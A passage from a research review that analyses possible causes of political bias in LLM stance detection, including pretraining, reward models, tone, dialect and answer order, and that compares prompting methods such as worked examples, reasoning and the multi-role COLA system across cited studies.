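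The lean may not come from the politics of the people who rated the answers. Fulay and colleagues also trained reward models on factual material, such as science questions, after removing the political content they found. Left-leaning statements still scored higher in 11 of 12 cases. The reward models were built on Pythia base models, whose pretraining data had the highest ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents among the four pretraining datasets Ceron and colleagues examined.

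Other evidence suggests that a base model's preferences survive later training. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten reward models built on Llama or Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Gemma-based model rated versions of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one rated versions of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same human preferences. Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on identical data, and the difference between the two families persisted. These values aren't partisan, but the result means the same human feedback can produce different preferences in different models.

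OLMo 3 allows the closest comparison of training stages, because its developers released the data and the intermediate versions. Ceron and colleagues found that the base model's positions leaned the same way as the tuned versions' positions and differed mainly in strength. The tuning data contained less political material than the pretraining data, but that material was more one-sided. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by about 6.3 to 1 in the instruction examples and 4.5 to 1 in the preference data. For this model at least, later training seems to have strengthened preferences that pretraining had already created.

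Stance bias can also arise without training on human feedback. A figure in *Relative Counterfactual Contrastive Learning for Mitigating Pretrained Stance Bias in Stance Detection* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows BERT leaning against the feminist movement and GPT-2 leaning in favor of it. Both are older models that had no such training.

Later training could also teach a model to avoid harsh labels, whatever the target. This might explain why the models that Kotte tested missed so much opposition to abortion. But two of the three models often applied a harsh label wrongly. Mistral labeled 60.4% of non-hateful tweets as hate speech, and Qwen labeled 53.3% that way. The three models also differ in their base models and their later training, so Kotte's comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

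### Tone mistaken for stance

If a model infers stance from tone, it will label cheerful neutral texts "favor" and angry ones "against," and changing the politician's name should not change the label.

On SemEval's tweets, this could produce a large lean. These shares come from the breakdown by Li and colleagues:

| Gold label | Positive tone | Neutral tone | Negative tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favor | 40% | 8% | 52% |
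| None | 29% | 11% | 59% |
| Against | 28% | 3% | 69% |

A model that judged stance by tone alone would label 29% of the no-stance tweets "favor" and 59% "against," a lean of −30 points, even if it preferred no target. Zhang and colleagues reported the opposite tendency for ChatGPT on abortion, so tone is unlikely to explain that result unless the neutral abortion tweets were unusually positive in tone.

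Tone is also a poor guide to stance in SemEval's other tweets. More than half of the favorable tweets have a negative tone, and tweets with a positive tone more often oppose their target than favor it.

Li and colleagues measured how recall varied with tone. Both GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2 tended to label texts with a positive tone "favor" and those with a negative tone "against" by mistake. The next table gives RStd, the spread in recall across the stance labels, for each tone:

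| Dataset and model | Positive tone | Neutral tone | Negative tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval: GPT-3.5 | 29.37 | 25.22 | 26.80 |
| SemEval: LLaMA-2 | 22.20 | 23.65 | 7.56 |
| P-Stance: GPT-3.5 | 33.79 | 23.48 | 13.88 |
| P-Stance: LLaMA-2 | 33.32 | 19.98 | 16.77 |
| VAST: GPT-3.5 | 36.33 | 19.75 | 30.03 |
| VAST: LLaMA-2 | 30.19 | 5.79 | 14.63 |

If tone caused most of the bias, RStd should be lowest for texts with a neutral tone. That is true of both models on VAST. On SemEval, GPT-3.5's RStd hardly varies with tone, and LLaMA-2's is highest for neutral-toned tweets, although SemEval has few of them.

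P-Stance gives the strongest evidence that tone matters. On tweets with a positive tone, GPT-3.5's recall for "favor" and its recall for "against" differed by 68 points, which is twice the RStd. When Li and colleagues grouped the same dataset by politician instead, the largest gap was 22 points, for Trump.

But the tweets in these groups differ in more than tone. A tweet that opposes Trump in a positive tone is often sarcastic or praises a rival, which makes its stance hard for any reader to recognize. Low recall on such tweets therefore doesn't prove that the model relied on tone. In addition, GPT-4 supplied the tone labels for P-Stance and VAST, and a text's stance may have influenced its label.

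The models' explanations of their labels offer some clues. In one example, a model labelled a tweet that called Republicans "dumb as dirt" as being against Biden, explaining that the insult showed a critical attitude toward him. Another tweet accused a pro-choice advocate of hypocrisy for circumcising a baby. A model labelled it as favoring legal abortion, which Li and colleagues attribute to a preference for the target. But the model's explanation describes the tweet's author as pro-choice, so the model may instead have confused the author with the person being criticized.

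### Guesses about the author

A model might also infer what kind of person wrote a text and choose the stance it associates with such people. Its lean on neutral text would then depend on dialect or writing style. The direction could differ between targets, since a model might associate one dialect with opposing Trump and supporting Biden.

Dubreuil and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3-8B, Mistral-7B, Falcon-7B and FLAN-T5-large for this tendency. To study dialect, they ran P-Stance through a program that estimates the variety of English in a tweet. The program identified 339 tweets as African American English and 20,575 as Standard American English. They drew 1,000 random samples, each with equal numbers of tweets from the two dialects and equal numbers for and against the politician, and compared the models' recall for the two dialects.

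Dubreuil and colleagues report very little dialect bias overall. Only FLAN-T5 was more likely to recognize opposition to Trump in African American English. It was also more likely to recognize opposition to Biden in Standard American English, and they describe both effects as small. Their abstract makes a much stronger claim than these results support, that language models wrongly associate African American English with opposition to Trump.

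The gap in recall between dialects, averaged over politicians and stances, was 4 points for GPT-3.5 and 7 to 9 points for the other models. If the tweets were split evenly among three politicians and two stances, each comparison would use only about 56 tweets in African American English. Chance alone would then produce an average gap of 4 or 5 points.

Reading level had a larger effect for most models. Dubreuil and colleagues sorted posts from a debate website, and another set of tweets about Biden and Trump, into four levels with the Flesch formula, which uses sentence and word length. The average gaps in recall ranged from 7 points for Llama to 20 for Falcon.

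The largest reported effect was on posts against marijuana, where Mistral's recall was as much as 40 points lower when the writing was simple. The model therefore seems to have associated simple writing with support. But the sample is small, with only about 180 posts against marijuana spread over four reading levels.

The direction of the effect depended on the target and the model. GPT-3.5, Mistral and FLAN-T5 tended to read complex posts as favoring Barack Obama, while Falcon did the reverse. GPT-3.5 and Llama tended to read complex posts as opposing gay rights. Reading level made little difference on abortion.

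These results don't establish that the models were guessing about the authors, because simple and complex posts can also differ in length, arguments and how openly they state a position. Some models also often gave no stance, although the prompt allowed only "favor" and "against." Llama gave neither answer for 61% of the P-Stance tweets, and Mistral gave neither for 66% of the tweets in the other Biden and Trump dataset. A gap in recall may therefore reflect which texts a model gave no stance for, rather than which stance it associated with the author.

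### A preference for certain answers

A model may favor an answer because of its wording or its place in the list, much as Zheng and colleagues found that models favor certain letters in multiple-choice tests. This preference doesn't depend on the target, so the lean should be the same for every politician when the sentences are the same. The lean should also change when researchers reorder or rename the options.

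The same preference can still look like a target preference when the texts about each target differ in clarity. Suppose a model never labels neutral texts "favor," but the order of the options doubles the odds that it answers "against" instead of "neutral." The share of clearly neutral texts it labels "against" might then rise from 5% to about 10%, and the share of vaguer neutral texts from 30% to about 46%. If most tweets about one politician are clear and most tweets about another are vague, the model will lean much more against the second, even though its preference for "against" is the same for both.

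Potter and colleagues found that the base version of Llama 3-70B voted for Trump 15 times, all when the prompt listed Trump before Biden. This weakens the comparison between base and tuned models, because the base model's greater support for Trump may partly reflect the order of the names.

Changing the format of a stance prompt can also change the apparent preference among targets. Li and colleagues tried three templates on SemEval, each with worked examples. Two listed the options as "favor," "against" and "neutral," while the other added letters and put "against" first. These are the values of Bias-TPB, their measure of target preference:

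| Template | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Words, standard question | 13.47 | 27.56 |
| Words, reworded question | 15.88 | 23.75 |
| Letters, "against" first | 25.88 | 18.14 |

The lettered template had the highest score for GPT-3.5 and the lowest for LLaMA-2, although the targets were the same. Because the letters, the order and the wording all changed, the comparison doesn't show which of them mattered. It also doesn't show whether either model used "against" more often when that option came first.

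### Gold labels that hide the author's view

Some apparent errors may be correct guesses about what the tweet's author believes. A SemEval tweet labelled "neither" can still hint at the view expressed by its removed hashtag.

A model that guesses the author's side could show a lean without preferring either side itself. Suppose opponents of a politician wrote 60 of 100 tweets labelled "neither," supporters wrote 20, and people with no view wrote the rest. If the model correctly guesses the author's side for half of the opponents' tweets and half of the supporters' tweets, and answers "neutral" for all others, it will label 30 tweets "against" and 10 "favor," a lean of −20 points. For a politician with the opposite mix of authors, the lean would be +20.

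Researchers could test this by checking whether the removed hashtags match the model's errors. If tweets that once ended in #HillNo account for most of the "against" labels, the model is picking up real hints. If the model labels tweets that once ended in #Hillary4President "against" just as often, hints can't explain the errors. None of the studies above made this check.

Deciding when a hint counts as a stance also takes judgment. *Examining the Influence of Political Bias on Large Language Model Performance* (Ng, Cruickshank and Lee, 2024) gives the example of a tweet that asks God for more patience, with atheism as the target. The tweet makes no claim about atheism, but its writer is clearly religious. Three of the five models compared in the paper labelled it "for," one "against" and one "neutral." The researchers describe the tweet as suggesting a belief in atheism, which is hard to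 reconcile with a prayer.

Even careful annotators often disagree. Ceron and colleagues had two people label 200 documents as supporting, rejecting or neutral toward eight policies. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It ranged from 0.89 on environmental protection to 0.48 on restrictive financial policy. Less reliable labels could therefore make the same model appear more biased on one policy than on another.

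Human labels can hide a lean as well as create one. In *ChatGPT-4 Outperforms Experts and Crowd Workers in Annotating Political Twitter Messages* (2023), GPT-4, political experts and crowd workers guessed the party of each tweet's author. All three guessed "Democrat" too often, and the crowd workers did so most. This shared error was visible because each author's true party was known. Stance datasets use human labels as the standard, so an error that people and models share counts as a correct answer.

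Errors in the gold labels can't explain the name-swap results. A wrong label stays wrong for every name, so it can't make a model's answer change when only the name changes. The objection about gold labels is much stronger against studies that compare different tweets about different targets.

### Differences between datasets

The choice of dataset can reverse the apparent direction of political bias. In a study presented at a 2025 conference on web and social media, Ng and colleagues used three datasets: SemEval, Elections2016 (tweets about candidates in the 2016 US election) and BASIL (US news articles). They refer to seven models, but their tables list eight: GPT-3.5 and seven open models, including versions of Falcon, Llama 2 and Mistral.

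Each model judged whether statements were for, against or neutral, using four different prompts. The first did not name a target. The second named the target, the third also included an instruction to reason step by step, and the last included an instruction to consider the statement's political bias first.

Ng and colleagues classified 2,606 stances as right-leaning and 1,499 as left-leaning, then compared the models' scores on the two groups. Support for Trump counted as right-leaning, for example, and support for Clinton as left-leaning. Neutral texts were not part of this comparison. These are the average scores of the eight models with the two simplest prompts, calculated from the published table:

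| Dataset | No target named: left | No target named: right | Target named: left | Target named: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BASIL | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| SemEval | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| Elections2016 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.77 |

In the paper's table, the models did better on left-leaning stances in SemEval and on right-leaning ones in Elections2016. The sides are reversed in the paper's text, so either the table or the text must be wrong. In both versions, the models did better on opposite sides in the two datasets.

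The gap between left and right was statistically significant in all three datasets. Ng and colleagues found no significant differences between models or between prompts, and concluded that the bias comes mainly from the data. But they averaged each model's gaps over all three datasets, which partly cancels out gaps in opposite directions. Two models with quite different biases could therefore have similar averages.

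The SemEval result may reflect a tendency to answer "favor" rather than a political lean. Ng and colleagues counted support for all five SemEval targets as left-leaning and opposition as right-leaning, so a model that tended to answer "favor" would do better on the left-leaning stances. Elections2016 is less affected by this problem because each side includes support for one candidate and opposition to the other.

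In Elections2016, the average gap was 0.20 whether or not the prompt named the target. This suggests that the name in the prompt was not the main cause, although many of the tweets probably mention the candidates anyway. In SemEval, the gap grew from 0.19 to 0.30 when the prompt named the target.

Ng and colleagues suggest that differences in data collection and human labelling are responsible, but they tested neither. The datasets also differ in their targets, their tone and the difficulty of their texts. Any of these could interact with a bias in the model, so a difference between datasets doesn't rule out the model as a source of the lean.

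### An experiment to separate the causes

To separate these explanations, researchers could write neutral sentences and change one feature at a time. Because the sentences would be new, no author's hidden view could affect the gold labels. Several annotators should still confirm that every version is neutral, without seeing the other versions. The explanations predict different changes in the lean:

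| Explanation | What should change the lean |
|---|---|
| Pretraining associations | The politician's name, even in the base model |
| Later training | The politician's name, but more strongly after tuning |
| Tone mistaken for stance | A more positive or negative tone, whatever the name |
| Guesses about the author | Dialect or reading level, in a direction that may depend on the name |
| Preference for an answer | The order or wording of the options, whatever the name |
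| Hidden views in gold labels | Nothing, since the lean should disappear on the new sentences |

Testing 150 sentences with two politicians, three tones, two dialects and all six orders of the three labels would take 10,800 prompts for each version of a model, less than 2% of the number that Elbouanani and colleagues used for each model in each language. Rewriting the tone is also practical. Li and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to change the wording and emotion of texts without changing the stance, and human reviewers judged that 91% of the rewrites met the instructions.

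Running the test on OLMo 3 before and after each stage of tuning would show when the lean appears. Since base models follow instructions poorly, researchers should compare the probabilities the model assigns to the three labels instead of its written answers. They could also test the effect of human feedback directly by tuning copies of one base model on preference datasets that differ only in political content.

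None of the studies above isolates any of the five causes on neutral political text. The name-swap experiment comes closest because it isolates the effect of the name. However, it doesn't separate pretraining from later training or report results for neutral sentences on their own. The studies of base and tuned models measure opinions, not stance labels. The tests of tone and dialect compare different texts, and the stance prompts that changed the order of the answers also changed their wording.

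## What instructions, reasoning and examples in the prompt change

Researchers who use a model through a company's interface usually can't retrain it, but they can change the prompt. Studies of stance detection have tried three additions: an instruction to ignore the model's own attitude, a request for reasoning, and labelled examples. Many studies add reasoning and examples together, which hides the effect of each. In paraphrase, the main prompts are:

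| Prompt | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Plain | Stance detection means working out a text's attitude toward a target. Is this sentence in favor of Clinton, against her or neutral? |
| Instruction | The same, plus: go only by what the sentence contains and leave out your own attitude toward the target. |
| Reasoning alone | What stance does this tweet express toward Clinton? Think step by step. |
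| Examples alone | Here are some tweets with their correct labels. Now label this one. |
| Worked examples | Here are some tweets, each with an explanation and a label. Answer for the new tweet, then give its label. |

### Bias-TPB under three prompts

Li and colleagues compared the plain prompt, the instruction and a prompt with four worked examples. They picked the four texts at random from the training data, supplied the correct labels and had GPT-4 write the explanations. These are the resulting values of Bias-TPB, the average spread in recall across the stance labels:

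| Dataset and model | Plain | Instruction | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval: GPT-3.5 | 22.64 | 21.87 | 13.47 |
| SemEval: LLaMA-2 | 17.59 | 16.37 | 27.56 |
| P-Stance: GPT-3.5 | 5.43 | 5.79 | 6.61 |
| P-Stance: LLaMA-2 | 9.09 | 8.94 | 11.57 |
| VAST: GPT-3.5 | 28.44 | 26.77 | 8.40 or 18.40 |
| VAST: LLaMA-2 | 7.76 or 17.76 | 4.86 | 9.64 |

Two of the VAST cells have two values because the paper's tables disagree. The values in each pair differ by exactly 10, which suggests a typing error. Worked examples lowered Bias-TPB for GPT-3.5 whichever value is correct. For LLaMA-2, they raised it slightly if the plain prompt scored 7.76, but nearly halved it if the plain prompt scored 17.76.

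Li and colleagues conclude that prompt engineering "fails to effectively mitigate" the bias. The results for the instruction support this, since it changed Bias-TPB by less than two points in five of the six comparisons. But the conclusion is too strong for GPT-3.5 with worked examples. The examples cut its Bias-TPB by 40% on SemEval and by at least 35% on VAST, and raised its F1 from 52.8 to 67.6 on SemEval and from 49.9 to 69.9 on VAST. Worked examples are not a general remedy, though, because the same kind of prompt made LLaMA-2 worse on SemEval for all five targets.

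Even the improvement in GPT-3.5 depends on the format. With worked examples and the lettered template that puts "against" first, its Bias-TPB on SemEval was 25.88, higher than the 22.64 it scored with the plain prompt. Li and colleagues did not try the plain prompt with lettered options, so it isn't clear whether the examples still helped in that format.

On P-Stance, neither the instruction nor the worked examples reduced the largest gap between recall for "favor" and recall for "against", which was for Trump. GPT-3.5's gap was 22 points with the plain prompt, 23 with the instruction and 25 with worked examples. LLaMA-2's gaps were 32, 32 and 38 points.

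The instruction has a small effect on average but larger effects on individual targets. With LLaMA-2, RStd fell from 24.41 to 14.75 for the feminist movement but rose from 15.12 to 25.76 for atheism, where F1 also dropped by nearly 10 points. A researcher who studied only one of these targets could conclude that the instruction works well or that it does harm, depending on the target.

Li and colleagues also tried warning the model that a sentence's sentiment may not match the author's attitude toward the target. Their measure of tone bias, Bias-SSC, rose in four of the six comparisons. The largest reduction was for GPT-3.5 on SemEval, from 27.13 to 23.75, and most of it came from tweets with a neutral tone. On tweets with a positive tone, where the warning should have mattered more, the spread in recall rose slightly, from 29.37 to 30.52.

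Telling a model to set aside its attitude addresses only one cause of error. It doesn't address a lean caused by the order of the options. If a politician's name changes how the model interprets the rest of the sentence, the model may follow the instruction as far as it can and still give the same label. Kotte's depersonalized prompt, which forbade opinions, also failed to restore most of the missing opposition to abortion.

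### The neutral label with worked examples

Bias-TPB doesn't show which label improved or got worse, but the F1 for "neutral" gives an indication. These estimates come from the same calculation as the earlier ones for GPT-3.5 with the plain prompt:

| Target | GPT-3.5, plain | GPT-3.5, worked examples | LLaMA-2, plain | LLaMA-2, worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillary Clinton | 39 | 59 | 69 | 44 |
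| Feminist movement | 39 | 50 | 42 | 16 |
| Legalization of abortion | 36 | 58 | 55 | 46 |
| Atheism | 32 | 44 | 40 | 52 |
| Climate change is a real concern | 36 | 70 | 33 | 42 |

GPT-3.5 improved on the neutral label for every target. LLaMA-2 improved on atheism and climate change but got worse on the other three targets, including Clinton, the only politician in the table.

The standard SemEval score, which averages the F1 for "favor" and "against," can hide such a loss. On the feminist movement, worked examples raised LLaMA-2's score from 66.6 to 71.5, so a researcher using that score would have preferred the longer prompt. But the RStd with worked examples was 35.98, which means that the best and worst recalls were at least 76 points apart and the worst was at most 24%. The worst recall must have been for "neutral," because a recall that low for "favor" or "against" would have kept the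 score below 70. LLaMA-2 therefore mislabelled at least three quarters of the neutral tweets about the feminist movement when given worked examples.

These numbers still don't show a lean, because Li and colleagues don't report how many neutral tweets were labeled "favor" and how many "against" under each prompt.

### Separating examples from reasoning

Li and colleagues added examples and explanations at the same time, as Zhang and colleagues did with StSQA, so neither comparison shows which of the two mattered. Wang and colleagues provide a better test, because they ran a prompt with two labelled examples both with and without written explanations. These are the average F1 scores for "favor" and "against" over eight tests on politicians:

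| Prompt | text-davinci-003 | gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 70.3 | 76.3 |
| Two labelled examples | 75.2 | 78.3 |
| Two labelled examples with explanations | 76.5 | 79.0 |

Most of the gain came from the examples, which added 4.9 points for the older model and 2.0 for the newer one. The explanations added 1.3 and 0.7.

The explanations also helped unevenly. With text-davinci-003, they lowered the score on all five tests about a single politician, by 0.2 to 2.2 points. The average rose only because of large gains on tweets judged for both Trump and Clinton (6.4 points) and for both Trump and Ted Cruz (9.7 points). Written steps may be more useful when the model has to keep two people apart. This experiment gives little reason to expect explanations to help much with a single politician, which is the usual case in stance detection.

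The scores exclude the F1 for "neutral," so they can't show whether examples or explanations made the models less likely to find a stance in neutral text. Wang and colleagues tested StSQA on neutral tweets, where it beat the direct question by 9.5 points, but they did not test the prompt with labels alone on those tweets.

*Contextualized Prompting For Stance Detection On Social Media* reports separate tests of examples and reasoning on newer open models. One is GPT-OSS-20B, a model that OpenAI trained to reason before it answers. The researchers gave it either ten labelled examples without explanations or a cue to think step by step without examples. They scored the results by F1 averaged over all the labels, including the neutral one:

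| Dataset | Plain | Ten examples | Step-by-step cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval | 62.5 | 63.4 | 53.5 |
| US tweets on COVID-19 policy | 65.1 | 64.1 | 55.3 |
| Tweets on company mergers | 60.3 | 67.3 | 58.8 |
| German tweets on COVID-19 policy | 45.2 | 48.6 | 45.3 |

Examples clearly helped on the mergers and the German tweets. On the other two datasets, the differences of about one point were no larger than the variation between repeated runs. The step-by-step cue lowered the score by 9 to 10 points on SemEval and the US tweets. Three other models, Qwen2.5-32B, Gemma3-27B and Ministral3-14B, also did worse with the cue on every dataset except the German one.

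The researchers suggest that explicit reasoning doesn't help with short texts, but their comparison measures the effect of an awkwardly placed cue more than the effect of reasoning. They put the cue to reason after the space for the answer, and software restricted the answer to one of the permitted labels. A model that doesn't reason on its own would have had no room to write any steps before choosing. GPT-OSS-20B had probably already reasoned under the plain prompt, since the published settings leave its reasoning switched on.

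Other work has found little overall benefit from reasoning. In *Can Large Language Models Address Open-Target Stance Detection?*, Akash, Fahmy and Trabelsi (2024) had models name the target of a text and then judge the stance. In a preliminary experiment, chain-of-thought did about as well on stance as a prompt that only defined the task, and worse at naming the target. They chose the simpler prompt partly because *Prompting and Fine-Tuning Open-Sourced Large Language Models for Stance Classification* had found that this kind of prompt matched or beat both chain-of-thought and few-shot prompts on most datasets.

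*Stance Detection* (2023), a guide for political scientists, also describes mixed results for chain-of-thought and recommends caution with few-shot prompts when a prompt without examples works well enough. It notes that the researcher must extract the label from the model's explanation. Zephyr-7B never followed the required format, so the guide gives no score for it. Studies that count unusable answers as errors could mistake such failures for bias.

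### How reasoning can help or hurt

Asking for reasoning can make a model base its label on the text. If the model has to quote the words that express a view of the target before it chooses a label, it should find nothing to quote in a neutral text. The reasoning has to come first because a model writes its answer in order, so an explanation written after the label can't change it. The worked-example prompt of Li and colleagues puts the written answer before the label.

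In *Stay Tuned*, Griswold, Robbins and Pollard (2025) used a different order in what they call a chain-of-thought prompt. The model first scored a tweet, then explained its score, and the explanation went into a final prompt as an example. As with StSQA, a biased first answer could therefore carry over into later ones.

Reasoning can also hurt when the model builds a case from background knowledge about the target. In one SemEval tweet about the feminist movement, from the case study by Li and colleagues, the writer sarcastically remarks that equality also means the police "burying a domestic violence accusation against a female sports star." The model's explanation was that the writer objects to unequal treatment and therefore has a "likely favorable" attitude toward the movement. Li and colleagues present this as a biased judgment. The tweet doesn't praise the movement, so the link between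 disliking unequal treatment and supporting feminism came from the model, which also missed the sarcasm.

One such explanation doesn't prove that reasoning caused the error, because the model might have chosen "favor" anyway and then justified it. To find out, researchers would need to have the model label the same neutral texts with and without reasoning and count how many labels change in each direction.

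Experiments that add background to the prompt provide indirect evidence. In *Contextualized Prompting For Stance Detection On Social Media*, GPT-4o-mini wrote a short description of each target and a note on how each tweet related to its target. Without labelled examples, adding the description raised the average F1 of four models on SemEval by 5.1 points. Adding the note lowered it by 2.2 points, although the effect varied widely between models. GPT-4o-mini was instructed not to interpret the tweet, but 49% of the SemEval notes contained wording that attributed a stance or an attitude to someone.

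The same researchers also added other tweets by the tweet's author to the prompt. On the US tweets about COVID-19 policy, this sometimes turned a correct label into a wrong one. In 95.6% of those cases the new label was "favor" or "against," although about a third of the tweets in that dataset are neutral. Information about the author apparently led the models to find a stance that the tweet itself didn't express. Nguyen and Kim (2025), whose study the researchers summarize, found a similar effect with excerpts from Wikipedia and web searches, which lowered F1 by up to 27.9 points because models tended to adopt the stance of the excerpts.

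In these experiments, the background came from outside the model. Facts that a model recalls while reasoning might influence it in the same way, but none of these tests shows that they do. A plain description of the target helped more reliably than material about the tweet or its author, which suggests that it is a safer kind of background.

Self-consistency, which has the model reason several times and takes the most common label, doesn't remove the bias either. Li and colleagues compared it with a single attempt using worked examples. With self-consistency, GPT-3.5's Bias-TPB rose from 13.47 to 16.03 on SemEval and from 6.61 to 8.06 on P-Stance. LLaMA-2's stayed almost the same on SemEval (27.18) and fell from 11.57 to 6.34 on P-Stance. Voting cancels mistakes that vary between attempts, but it keeps a lean that appears in most of them.

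A more direct way to prevent a one-sided case is to ask the model to argue for every label, as Huang and colleagues do in KIRP, their reflective chain-of-thought system for tweets. KIRP reached an F1 of 84.05 on SemEval. But it passes the arguments to a separate trained classifier, so we can't tell from the score how much the arguments alone would improve a model's answers.

### How many examples, and with which labels

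Two early studies differed on how many examples help. Zhang and colleagues tried one to five worked examples on the abortion tweets and found that using several could confuse ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues found that results were poor with zero or one example, improved with two and then leveled off.

The tests differ in ways that could explain this. Zhang and colleagues studied one policy, and ChatGPT itself wrote the explanations in their examples. Wang and colleagues studied tweets about pairs of politicians, and their examples contained a discussion among experts. Both judged the prompts by overall performance, so neither result shows how many examples work best for neutral text.

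Wang and colleagues suggest that two examples are enough because one can show "favor" and the other "against." By that reasoning, a task with a third label needs a third example. If the prompt includes only supportive and hostile examples, the model may treat every text as taking a side, especially if the prompt doesn't define "neutral."

None of these studies tested this by adding or removing a neutral example while keeping everything else the same. Li and colleagues do not report the labels of their four random examples. About 26% of SemEval's tweets are neutral, so four random picks would include no neutral tweet about 30% of the time. If Li and colleagues drew separate examples for each target, the chance of having no neutral example for the feminist movement would be about 45%, because only 18% of that target's tweets are neutral. A lack of neutral examples could therefore have contributed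 to LLaMA-2's failure on that target. It can't be the whole explanation if both models received the same examples, because GPT-3.5's F1 for "neutral" rose from 39 to 50.

On P-Stance, all four examples in the prompt must have expressed a stance, because the training data contains no neutral tweets. A model that learned from them never to answer "neutral" would have made fewer mistakes on that dataset. But the same prompt could do badly on ordinary tweets about Trump or Biden, many of which take no side, and P-Stance scores would not show this.

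Zhang and colleagues' results weakly suggest that examples matter more when the score includes neutral text. Moving from the direct question to StSQA changed the standard score by between −0.3 and +2.2 points on SemEval's targets and raised it by 0.8 to 2.5 points on P-Stance. On VAST, whose score counts the neutral label, the gain was 6.6 points. One worked example may have shown ChatGPT how to treat a comment unrelated to the topic. But Zhang and colleagues do not give the label of the example they used on VAST, and the datasets differ in many ways besides how they are scored.

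The 2026 tests of GPT-OSS-20B used a safer design, with ten examples sampled by label. But the researchers did not control which labels were paired with which targets, and this can also bias the model. If the only hostile example in a prompt concerns Trump and the only friendly one concerns Biden, the prompt treats the candidates unequally even though its labels are balanced. Elbouanani and colleagues' prompt had this kind of problem because it included an example labelled "negative" for Marine Le Pen.

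A suitable experiment would test the same neutral tweets with several sets of four examples in the prompt. One set would have two favorable and two hostile examples, another would replace one of each with neutral ones, and a third would swap the politicians named in the examples. If the model's lean toward a politician changed between the first and third sets, the examples would be a source of that lean.

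### The gap between Biden and Trump in newer models

Griswold and colleagues tested the effects of examples and reasoning separately on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, using tweets about Biden and Trump from the 2020 campaign and its aftermath. The models scored each tweet from −1 to 1. One prompt asked for the score alone, another added four scored examples, and the third was the chain-of-thought prompt described above.

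To evaluate GPT-4o's scores for tweets by members of Congress, Griswold and colleagues assumed that politicians support their own party's candidate and oppose the other's. The correlation between the scores and this standard was 0.80 for Biden and 0.89 for Trump with the simple prompt, and 0.80 and 0.88 with chain-of-thought, so reasoning left the gap between the two candidates almost unchanged.

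The difference in correlation between the candidates may not be a bias in the model. A Democrat's factual announcement about Biden counts as support under this standard, so the correlation would be lower for Biden if more of the tweets about him were neutral. Among tweets by ordinary users, which human coders had scored, the difference was not statistically significant. A correlation can also miss a bias, because it would stay the same if a model scored every tweet about Biden 0.3 points too low.

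Griswold and colleagues also warn that chain-of-thought can make existing bias worse, but the study they cite gives little support to the warning. In that study, Ng and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 and open models and found no significant difference between prompts in how unequally the models treated left- and right-leaning stances. *Read Between the Lines* (2025), a study of political bias in Bangla news, describes the same comparison as showing that reasoning prompts classify stance best, though reasoning could raise accuracy and increase a bias at the same time.

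Nobody has run a comparable test on the strongest current models. In 2026 a separate team, Li and colleagues, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and several other models, but they gave GPT-5.6 and Claude no examples and turned their reasoning off. GPT-5.6 assigned a stance to at least 41% of the neutral Chinese messages. Running the same messages with reasoning on, and then with a few neutral examples, would show whether either change reduces that share.

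## What prompts with several expert roles change

A multi-role prompt has the model write as several experts before it chooses a label. For example, a linguist might comment on a tweet's wording and a political expert on its allusions. Several roles may notice more than a single reader would, and disagreement between them may show that the case for a label is weak. But the same model usually plays every role, so the roles all share its associations with a politician's name and may agree because of that shared bias.

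### Analysts, advocates and a judge

Lan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Stance Detection with Collaborative Role-Infused LLM-Based Agents*, describe COLA, a system in which GPT-3.5 Turbo plays seven roles for each text:

1. Three analysts read the text separately. A linguist explains grammar, tense, rhetoric and word choice. A subject specialist explains the people, events, parties and religions in the text and how they relate to the target. A heavy social media user interprets the content, emotional tone and implied meaning.
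2. Three advocates receive all the analyses. One must argue that the text favors the target, one that it opposes the target, and one that it is neutral. Each picks the three best pieces of evidence for the assigned label. They argue only once and don't see one another's arguments.
3. A judge reads the text and the three arguments, but not the analyses, and chooses "against," "favor" or "neutral."

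The neutral label therefore gets its own advocate, which it lacks in a plain prompt. But no prompt defines "neutral," and its advocate has a harder job than the other two because it must argue from what the text lacks, while they can cite an insult or a hashtag as evidence of a stance even in an off-topic tweet. The analysts may make this worse, because they are prompted to look for emotional tone and implied meaning even when the text implies nothing about the target.

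These are the average F1 scores for "favor" and "against" on SemEval, with and without parts of the system:

| Version | Trump | Clinton | Feminist movement | Abortion | Atheism | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 62.5 | 68.7 | 44.7 | 51.5 | 9.1 | 31.1 |
| COLA | 68.5 | 81.7 | 63.4 | 71.0 | 70.8 | 67.5 |
| COLA without analysts | 64.4 | 77.2 | 65.7 | 63.8 | 67.0 | 62.3 |
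| COLA without advocates | 64.7 | 74.9 | 62.5 | 39.2 | 59.6 | 53.4 |

The advocates mattered more than the analysts. Removing the advocates lowered scores by about 11 points on average, compared with about 4 for removing the analysts. On abortion, the judge did worse with the analyses alone (39.2) than GPT-3.5 did with a direct question and no experts (51.5). On the feminist movement, the system did slightly better without its analysts. The differences were smaller for the two politicians, especially Trump, where removing either stage lowered the score by about 4 points.

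The gain from expert roles depends heavily on which direct-question score is used for comparison. For the feminist movement, COLA is 18.7 points ahead of the score that Lan and colleagues obtained with a direct question, but 5.6 points behind the 69.0 that ChatGPT reached with one in 2022. The gain was also smaller for Flan-UL2, an open model from Google that was better at the task to begin with. It averaged 65.5 without roles and 68.2 with them.

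These scores leave out the neutral label, so they don't show how the roles affect neutral text. GPT-3.5's starting score on atheism was only 9.1, which means it correctly labeled at most about 22 of the 160 opposing tweets in that test set. If it labeled most of the others neutral, the advocates would have raised the score by making the judge more likely to assign a stance. That could also make the judge assign stances to neutral tweets.

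COLA's score counts the neutral label directly only on VAST, where COLA reached 73.0, compared with 68.9 for a step-by-step prompt. Most of VAST's neutral items are artificial, so this result gives little evidence of how COLA handles neutral tweets that discuss a politician.

### Several experts in one response

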